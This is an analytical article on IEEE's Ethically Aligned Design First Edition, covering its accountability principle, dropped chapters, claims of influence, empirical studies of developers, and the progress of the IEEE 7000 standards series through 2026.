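The First Edition changed accountability from a requirement that designers and operators be responsible, as in Version 2, to a requirement that A/IS "provide an unambiguous rationale for all decisions made". Meeting the new requirement does not ensure that anyone takes responsibility. A bank's software could give a clear reason for every loan it refuses while the bank, the software company and the data supplier blame each other for a mistake. People can also be responsible for something they cannot explain, as when a dog's owner is liable for a bite without knowing why the dog bit.

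The body of the chapter is closer to the old wording. The committee wrote that manufacturers must be accountable, and that it should be possible to divide culpability among creators and operators. It kept the register proposed in Version 1, so that anyone can always find out who is legally responsible for a system. People therefore remain answerable, but readers learn this only if they read past the headline. NSPE, for instance, printed the eight one-sentence principles for its members without the recommendations beneath them.

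Downes also worried that Version 2's discussion of moral agents shifted responsibility for an AI's actions from the designer to the machine. In his view, a machine that people design and own is not a moral agent. The First Edition's recommendations are consistent with that view, including one that A/IS should always be subordinate to human judgment and control. But the new headline makes it easier to misread the document as putting responsibility on the machine.

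Lionel Robert, of the University of Michigan, had complained that the accountability recommendations in Version 2 began with legislatures and courts and gave no role to universities or professional societies. He called this "a bit disappointing". The First Edition's recommendations still begin with legislatures and courts. A later recommendation names groups that should help to develop norms, including insurers, investors, police and engineers, but again leaves out universities and professional societies, even though IEEE is itself a professional society.

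It is hard for a system based on machine learning to give an unambiguous rationale for every decision. Software that follows written rules can report which rules it applied. A neural network instead calculates its decision by combining its inputs with a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. Its developers can save the whole calculation, which is unambiguous, but nobody can read it as a reason. They can also estimate which inputs mattered most. People can follow that kind of explanation, but two methods of estimation may disagree, and either may not match what the network did.

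Commenters had warned IEEE about this. Emil Vlad, a professional engineer, pointed out that people use AI for some problems because the problems are beyond them, so they may not understand the solutions either. Another respondent, writing about the AGI chapter, said that insisting on transparent reasoning might exclude deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, and suggested asking for systems "as transparent as possible". IEEE used "always" and "all" instead, though in the same chapter it conceded that some tasks "may defy simple explanation" and that machine learning might leave no clear record of how a system reached its current state. The heading of the chapter's detailed discussion of accountability omits "all", which could be a slip or left over from a milder draft.

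Read strictly, the principle would rule out much of the machine learning of 2019, at least for serious decisions, but IEEE did not tell people to avoid it. On a weaker reading, creators must record why they built and trained a system as they did. That is achievable and would help an investigator, but a rejected applicant would not learn from the record why the system turned them down.

### The three missing chapters

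The First Edition left out the chapters on AGI, autonomous weapons and mixed reality, which had filled 51 pages of Version 2. In the acknowledgements, IEEE wrote that it could not include them "for timing reasons" and that the committees were still at work. It said the chapters "could" appear in *Ethically Aligned Design* or another IEEE publication once they had completed their review and IEEE had accepted them.

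Lack of time alone does not explain the omissions well. The AGI and weapons committees had already produced chapters for both drafts, and four of the five committees that were new in Version 2 finished theirs. IEEE's description of the review suggests other possible reasons. Reviewers considered how mature each chapter was, whether the chapters agreed with one another, and whether they were consistent with IEEE's policy statements. They also considered IEEE's need to stay neutral, "and thus credible", in areas where it might later become active. A chapter that had problems on any of these grounds would also have been late, so "timing reasons" could be true without giving the main reason.

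IEEE described these as criteria for the whole book, however, and did not connect them to any particular chapter. The weapons chapter might have failed to meet them because Version 1 had called for a ban on weapons without meaningful human control, and an organisation that may want to write standards for a technology has a reason not to campaign against it. The AGI chapter had critics among the commenters, and Version 2's summary already had "alleged" in front of AGI. Neither point helps to explain the loss of the mixed reality chapter, which was much less contentious. Its committee had recently changed its name to Extended Reality, and the chapter may have been unfinished. IEEE seems more likely to have dropped the chapters for different reasons than to have made a single decision to avoid controversy.

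IEEE did not push these people out either. It still listed all three committees and thanked their five chairs by name, though it printed no explanation from them. Richard Mallah, who co-chaired the AGI committee, remained on the executive committee. Several researchers and associates of CSER, which studies risks to human survival, contributed to the remaining chapters.

IEEE set no date for the missing chapters, and it is unclear whether it later accepted any of them. It kept both drafts available, so readers can still consult the December 2017 versions, but only as candidate recommendations. The First Edition still lists the Geneva Conventions among the sources for its human rights principle, and in its law summary it still asks governments and industry to decide what people must never delegate to machines. It no longer has a separate chapter applying these ideas to weapons.

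### Recommendations, endorsement and promises

In the First Edition, IEEE dropped the word "candidate" from its recommendations and said that the community had since vetted the text. But it did not report the promised vote on each recommendation, and the criteria it described were partly about protecting IEEE's own position.

The text also gained a formal endorsement. While the Initiative was still editing the book, the Board of Governors of the IEEE Standards Association resolved that it "endorses and offers" the First Edition to businesses, governments and the public "for consideration and guidance". A page later, IEEE stated that the views were those of the authors and did not necessarily reflect its official policy. Its summary of the resolution on that page omitted the word "endorses" and said that the board "commends" the process and "offers" the work.

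The two statements are compatible, but only barely. The board governs only the Standards Association, not all of IEEE, and it recommended the book as guidance without adopting its contents as policy. The same distinction came up in 2018, when ARTICLE 19 described Version 2 in a submission as not an official IEEE document. The Standards Association added a note to the submission, stating that the text was "in fact an official IEEE document" but not an approved position statement. A company can therefore fairly cite the First Edition as IEEE's guidance, but not as its position.

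The board also praised the Initiative for reaching "extraordinary consensus" and credited more than a thousand experts with developing the text. IEEE's figures vary widely. The opening chapter mentions hundreds of experts, while *Ethically Aligned Design Report Offers Guidelines for AI* (Pretz, 2019), a notice in IEEE's member magazine, reports that thousands gave feedback. IEEE warned that the text did not necessarily reflect the views of every contributor, so "consensus" cannot mean that they all agreed.

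IEEE published the First Edition in 2019, as promised. The chapters are still organized by committee, although IEEE had said it would very likely rearrange the book by theme. A new opening chapter shows which principles each chapter covers. The glossary remained a separate document.

IEEE finally explained the two adjectives in A/IS, while admitting that both are hard to define. A system is "intelligent" if it uses algorithms and data to address complex problems, "including the capability of improving" by evaluating its earlier decisions. It is "autonomous" in a given domain if it can accomplish its tasks there despite changes in its environment. The first definition is unclear about a common kind of product, a model that its developers train once and then leave unchanged. Such a model learns from its errors during training but not in use, and IEEE did not specify whether learning during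 training is enough.

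## Criticism, use and influence (2019 to 2026)

IEEE hoped the First Edition would become a key reference for technologists, educators and policy makers. Its influence could take three forms, and each needs different evidence. Other writers can cite it, which their footnotes would show. Governments and other bodies can base their own rules on it, which one can check by comparing the texts and finding out who worked on both. Engineers can build systems differently because of it, which one can learn only by asking them.

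The First Edition came with IEEE's own list of results, which is weak evidence for them. Apart from the book, IEEE listed eight results, six of them under headings that begin with "The launch of". The eight include a forum on standards, a council set up with the MIT Media Lab, and a consortium to bring the treatise into engineering degrees. Under the consortium's heading, IEEE described it as still "being established".

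### The European guidelines

IEEE claimed more specifically in an endnote that the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence had named the treatise as "a major source of their inspiration". The group had 52 members from companies, universities, trade unions and campaign groups. It published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) three months before the First Edition came out.

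The draft does not support the claim. It mentions Ethically Aligned Design once, in a footnote. The group took its five principles (do good, do no harm, preserve human agency, be fair, operate transparently) from a project called AI4People, which had surveyed six existing documents on AI principles and sorted the principles under four headings from medical ethics and a fifth added for AI. The footnote lists those six documents, including Version 2, a House of Lords report and the principles of the Future of Life Institute, so the group was citing Version 2 second-hand. The group's examples of standards were ISO standards, the Fair Trade mark and the "Made in Europe" label, although the IEEE 7000 series was by then two years old.

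The case for influence through people is stronger. Raja Chatila, Virginia Dignum and Francesca Rossi sat on both the Initiative's executive committee and the European group, and all three co-wrote the AI4People paper. The group listed the Initiative among Chatila's affiliations. They could easily have carried ideas between these projects, but it is hard to tell in which direction. The First Edition, for example, cites the European draft when discussing trust.

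The two texts share some aims, such as human well-being and the ability to trace decisions. The European group was more careful about tracing decisions. It wrote that a record can show how a decision came about even when it cannot show why, whereas IEEE, three months later, asked for an unambiguous rationale for every decision. The group also kept autonomous weapons and self-improving AGI in its draft and noted that its members disagreed about how much concern these subjects deserved. IEEE could have done the same with its own chapters on them.

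The group may also have had a structural reason not to rely on the treatise. *Global Challenges in the Standardization of Ethics for Trustworthy AI*, an academic paper, points out that the European guidelines rest on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. A text meant for every country cannot rest on one jurisdiction's laws, so it tends to start from more general principles, which the group did not need because it already had the Charter.

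In the same endnote, IEEE wrote that the treatise had been guiding policy at the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), but named no policy. The OECD lists the treatise in its *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. The entry repeats IEEE's own description and gives no examples of use, and the OECD states that it neither vets nor endorses what it lists. In July 2026, an OECD analyst added IEEE 7000 to a separate database of policies, under the title *Standard Model Process for Addressing Ethical Concerns during System Design* (2026).

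Later claims of impact also come mostly from IEEE. It has written that policy makers worldwide are increasingly using the Initiative's work, but again gave no example. In *Seminar on Human Rights and ICT Standardisation*, IEEE described a report that presents IEEE's work as good practice, and called the treatise a "landmark effort". In a 2024 policy document, IEEE-USA, its American arm, wrote only that governments and others "could" use IEEE's standards and methods.

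### What developers do

Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, interviewed six people at five companies that develop AI. Two were small firms (in healthcare and process industry), one was a software company with more than 400 employees, and two were multinationals (in consulting and vehicles). Because people mean different things by "ethics", the researchers asked mainly about practices, such as whether anyone could trace a design decision to the person who made it. They then compared what each respondent worried about with what the company did about it, and did not count a worry as commitment unless it had led to action.

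All six respondents said that ethics was useful to their organisation, but answered "no" when asked whether their development practices took it into account.

The details are less bleak than that answer. Four of the five companies had taken steps to track who decided what and why, mostly by documenting it. The healthcare firm had removed some functions to make its system more predictable. All five worried about whether their own developers could understand the system, but only three had done anything about it. Respondents thought of harm mainly as physical injury and paid little attention to social effects. They also left final responsibility to users, while believing that users would gain little from technical details. These attitudes are hard to reconcile, because a factory worker cannot judge a machine's suggestion critically with only a vague idea of where it came from.

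Vakkuri and colleagues blamed a lack of tools. They argued that guidelines such as IEEE's set out principles but give little help in applying them, and that the Initiative had not yet produced any specific tools or methods for practitioners. The criticism was fair in 2019, when IEEE 7000 was still a draft. The study is less useful as a test of the treatise's influence, because six interviews cannot show how common a practice is and the First Edition had only just come out. In addition, the questions were about what companies did, and a company might document its decisions without anyone there having heard of IEEE.

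A tool may help, but less than one would hope. Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson (2019) tested one on undergraduates at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland and reported the results in *Ethically Aligned Design: An empirical evaluation of the RESOLVEDD-strategy*. RESOLVEDD is a nine-step procedure from business ethics for working through an ethical problem and justifying the decision. Five teams of four or five students had to use it while designing a prototype of a futuristic product.

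The students disliked the tool and cared more about whether their product would work, but being required to use it made them discuss ethical issues and write down their reasons. Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson concluded that the tool made the design process more transparent, but not the product, and that it did not deliver accountability. Several teams argued that nobody could hold them accountable for a mere prototype. The researchers also concluded that this kind of commitment ends when the outside pressure ends. No team worked without the tool, so the study cannot show how much difference it made, and students on a course work under very different conditions from engineers with a deadline.

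Still, the conclusion about pressure bears on the common objection that nobody enforces voluntary principles. A company that ignores the treatise loses nothing. Vakkuri and colleagues similarly argued from their interviews that regulation forces developers to consider ethical issues and makes them more aware of those issues. Their evidence supports the first claim better than the second. The respondent from the healthcare firm said that its staff thought about ethics "even less" because the rules were already so clear. This may be good for patients, who benefit from what the developers do and not from how much they reflect on it, but regulation covers only the problems that legislators have noticed.

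A related worry is that voluntary principles substitute for law, because companies can point to them when a legislature proposes something stricter. IEEE did not encourage this, and in the First Edition it asked governments to regulate for public safety, but a company can still praise the principles while lobbying against such regulation.

### A guide for business and a certificate

IEEE responded to the criticism that Ethically Aligned Design was impractical with a guide for companies, a certification programme and the standards. The committee that produced the guide, *Ethically Aligned Design for Business*, included members from IBM, Google, Salesforce and Intel, according to slides by Havens (2022), *The Role of Ethically Aligned Design for Business*.

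Its most usable part is a list of records that a team should keep, including the product's intended uses, the uses it is not meant for, key decisions, known incidents, and short factual descriptions of each model and dataset. Much of the rest concerns staff and culture. The committee told companies to recruit a core team, find "evangelists" in each department and reward ethical decisions. The document partly meets the criticism about tools, but it does not explain to developers how to make a particular system fairer.

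The guide makes the Initiative's usual argument that ethics is good for business, with figures largely from consulting firms. In a Capgemini survey of more than 4,400 consumers, 41% said they would complain if an AI interaction raised ethical issues, and 34% said they would stop dealing with the company. People often don't do what they say they would in surveys, and Capgemini itself sells AI services. The guide also reports that 41% of senior executives said they had abandoned an AI system after someone raised an ethical issue, which is more interesting because it concerns past actions.

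Certification began as the Ethics Certification Program for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems, which aimed to create a series of marks for transparency, accountability and reduced algorithmic bias. The First Edition is inconsistent about how far the programme had got, stating in one place that IEEE "offers" a route to certification and in another that it "intends to offer" one. IEEE now has a certification programme called CertifAIEd. A public list of certified systems, with the reasons others failed, would be much better evidence of uptake than the programme's existence.

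### IEEE 7000 from project to use

IEEE 7000 is a better answer to the complaint about tools. The Standards Association approved the project in 2016 and published the standard in September 2021. In November 2022 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted it as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. IEEE credits the Initiative's committee on methods with inspiring the project. The standard also builds on *Ethical IT Innovation*, a book by Sarah Spiekermann that predates Version 1, so the treatise was only one of its sources.

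Companies usually apply the standard through a method called value-based engineering, which has three main steps:

1. The team describes the planned system, the setting in which people will use it, and everyone it may affect, including people who never use it.
2. The team asks what the system could do to those people. It looks for benefits and harms, for effects on people's character, and for conflicts with moral duties and with the local culture. It then groups the answers under values, such as privacy or fairness, and ranks them.
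3. The team turns the most important values into "ethical value requirements", and uses risk analysis to derive technical or organisational requirements from these.

Suppose a city is planning an online portal, and older residents worry about losing the help they now get at a counter. The team could record this concern under inclusion, require that every public service be available without the portal, and then specify a telephone line and a printed form. Anyone who later wanted to cancel the telephone line could look up why it was there.

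This goes further than the students' paper trail, because the reasons become requirements for the system. But IEEE 7000 is a standard for a process, so a company that complies by looking for ethical problems and following them up can still reach a bad answer. Under value-based engineering, organisations should also consider giving up a project if they cannot resolve its ethical problems, even when that costs them money. The Initiative had seldom acknowledged so frankly that ethics and profit can conflict.

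The City of Vienna announced in October 2024 that it would apply value-based engineering to mein.wien, its portal for residents, and aim for at least one certification against the standard. The announcement is evidence that a public body outside IEEE has taken up the method, but not that the portal changed as a result. An Austrian training company has used the method to assess new business software, and Austria's standards body has certified individuals in it since 2024. Because so many of the examples come from Austria, a few committed people there may account for much of the uptake.

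A 2025 white paper from the European Defence Agency recommends value-based engineering, a method that grew partly out of the Initiative, for the design of all AI systems in defence. The paper does not repeat the weapons committee's call for a ban.

### The other thirteen projects

In 2019, IEEE listed fourteen standards projects in the series and credited committees of the Initiative with inspiring eight of them. By 2026, nine of the fourteen had become published documents.

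| Number | Subject | Committee credited | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7000 | Ethical concerns in system design | Methods | Published (2021) |
| 7001 | Transparency | General Principles | Published (2021) |
| 7002 | Data privacy | Personal data | Published (2022) |
| 7003 | Algorithmic bias | none | Published (2024) |
| P7004 | Data on children and students | Personal data | In progress |
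| 7005 | Employers' data on staff | Personal data | Published (2021) |
| P7006 | Personal data agents | Personal data | Probably lapsed |
| 7007 | Formal vocabulary for robot ethics | none | Published (2021) |
| P7008 | Nudging | Affective computing | In progress |
| 7009 | Fail-safe design | none | Published (2024) |
| 7010 | Well-being | Well-being | Published (2020) |
| P7011 | Trustworthiness of news sources | none | In progress |
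| 7012 | Machine-readable privacy terms | none | Published (2026) |
| P7013 | Facial analysis | none | Probably dropped |

The two "probably" entries are inferences. The authorisation for P7006 ran only until the end of 2021, according to IEEE's *Standard for Personal Data Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agent* (2017). P7013 belonged to IEEE's committee on the social implications of technology, but it is not among the current or finished projects on the committee's page *PARs Under Development*. (A PAR is the request that authorises a project.) Another committee could have taken it over.

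The work has often been slow. IEEE authorised 7012 in December 2017, approved it in November 2025 and published it in January 2026 (IEEE, 2026). The standard reverses the usual arrangement, in which a website sets the terms and the visitor clicks "agree". The individual points to one or more ready-made agreements, the company must accept one of them, and both keep a matching signed record. This is close to the First Edition's idea of data agency. Whether it matters depends on companies agreeing to take part, and they have little reason to do so unless the law requires it or their customers insist.

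P7008, on nudging, dates from June 2017 and is still in progress. ISO may finish first, since Estonia's standards body lists a draft international standard on AI-enhanced nudging, *prEN ISO/IEC 25029* (2026). P7004 appears to have started again. It was on the 2019 list, but IEEE's *Standard for Child and Student Data Governance* gives its authorisation date as June 2020.

Two of the published documents take up problems that the drafts had left open. The committees had never agreed on a common vocabulary, and 7007 defines terms so that roboticists and ethicists can understand each other. However, readers need to know some formal logic to follow the definitions, according to the RAI Toolkit's *IEEE 7007 2021*. The well-being project began as a standard for a "metric" and ended as a recommended practice for assessing a system's impact on well-being, according to the title given in the Norwegian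 research centre NorwAI's summary of IEEE's AI standards. The new title suggests an outside check on the system rather than a number for it to maximise.

IEEE also added 7014, on machines that imitate empathy, to the series in 2024, and in 2026 it published a companion document on general-purpose AI systems that act as a person's partner. Monique Morrow, who co-chaired the committee behind the missing mixed reality chapter, now leads two standards projects on related technology, one on the metaverse and one on extended reality. The same committee has no project on autonomous weapons or AGI.

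### Safety first, and flourishing

The Initiative's executive committee agreed in 2023 to start again under the name Global Initiative 2.0. IEEE wants it to move AI governance from "merely mitigating risks" to a "Safety First Principle" and "Safety by Design", for generative AI models as well as older systems. The plans include a report called "Beyond Risk Framing in AI Governance", possible new standards for large language models, toolkits for particular industries, a community of "AI Safety Champions", and a campaign to publicize the 7000 series. IEEE describes all of this as future work and lists no finished report or toolkit.

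It is unclear what the principle would change. Engineers cannot make a system safe without estimating what could go wrong and how badly, and IEEE 7000, which the renewed Initiative wants to promote, is usually applied with risk analysis. IEEE complains that people often misunderstand "safety" when they apply it to systems that combine technology and society, but does not define the term. It offers no test for "Safety by Design", such as the one the AGI committee proposed in Version 1.

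A separate group, IEEE's *Global Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) Flourishing Initiative*, continues the work on well-being. It names the treatise's well-being chapter and IEEE 7010 as its starting points, and is open to non-members of IEEE. It plans guidelines, indicators, workshops and proposals for extending 7010. IEEE lists no results so far for either this group or the renewed Initiative.

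"Flourishing" is broader than well-being, since it also covers social cohesion, trust in institutions and the state of the environment. IEEE wants it to serve both as a "north star" and as a measurable standard. Only a standard has to be precise, and each addition makes flourishing harder to measure. A chatbot might make its users less lonely while its data centre strains the local water supply. Someone would still have to weigh one effect against the other to decide whether the system contributes to flourishing, however many indicators were used.
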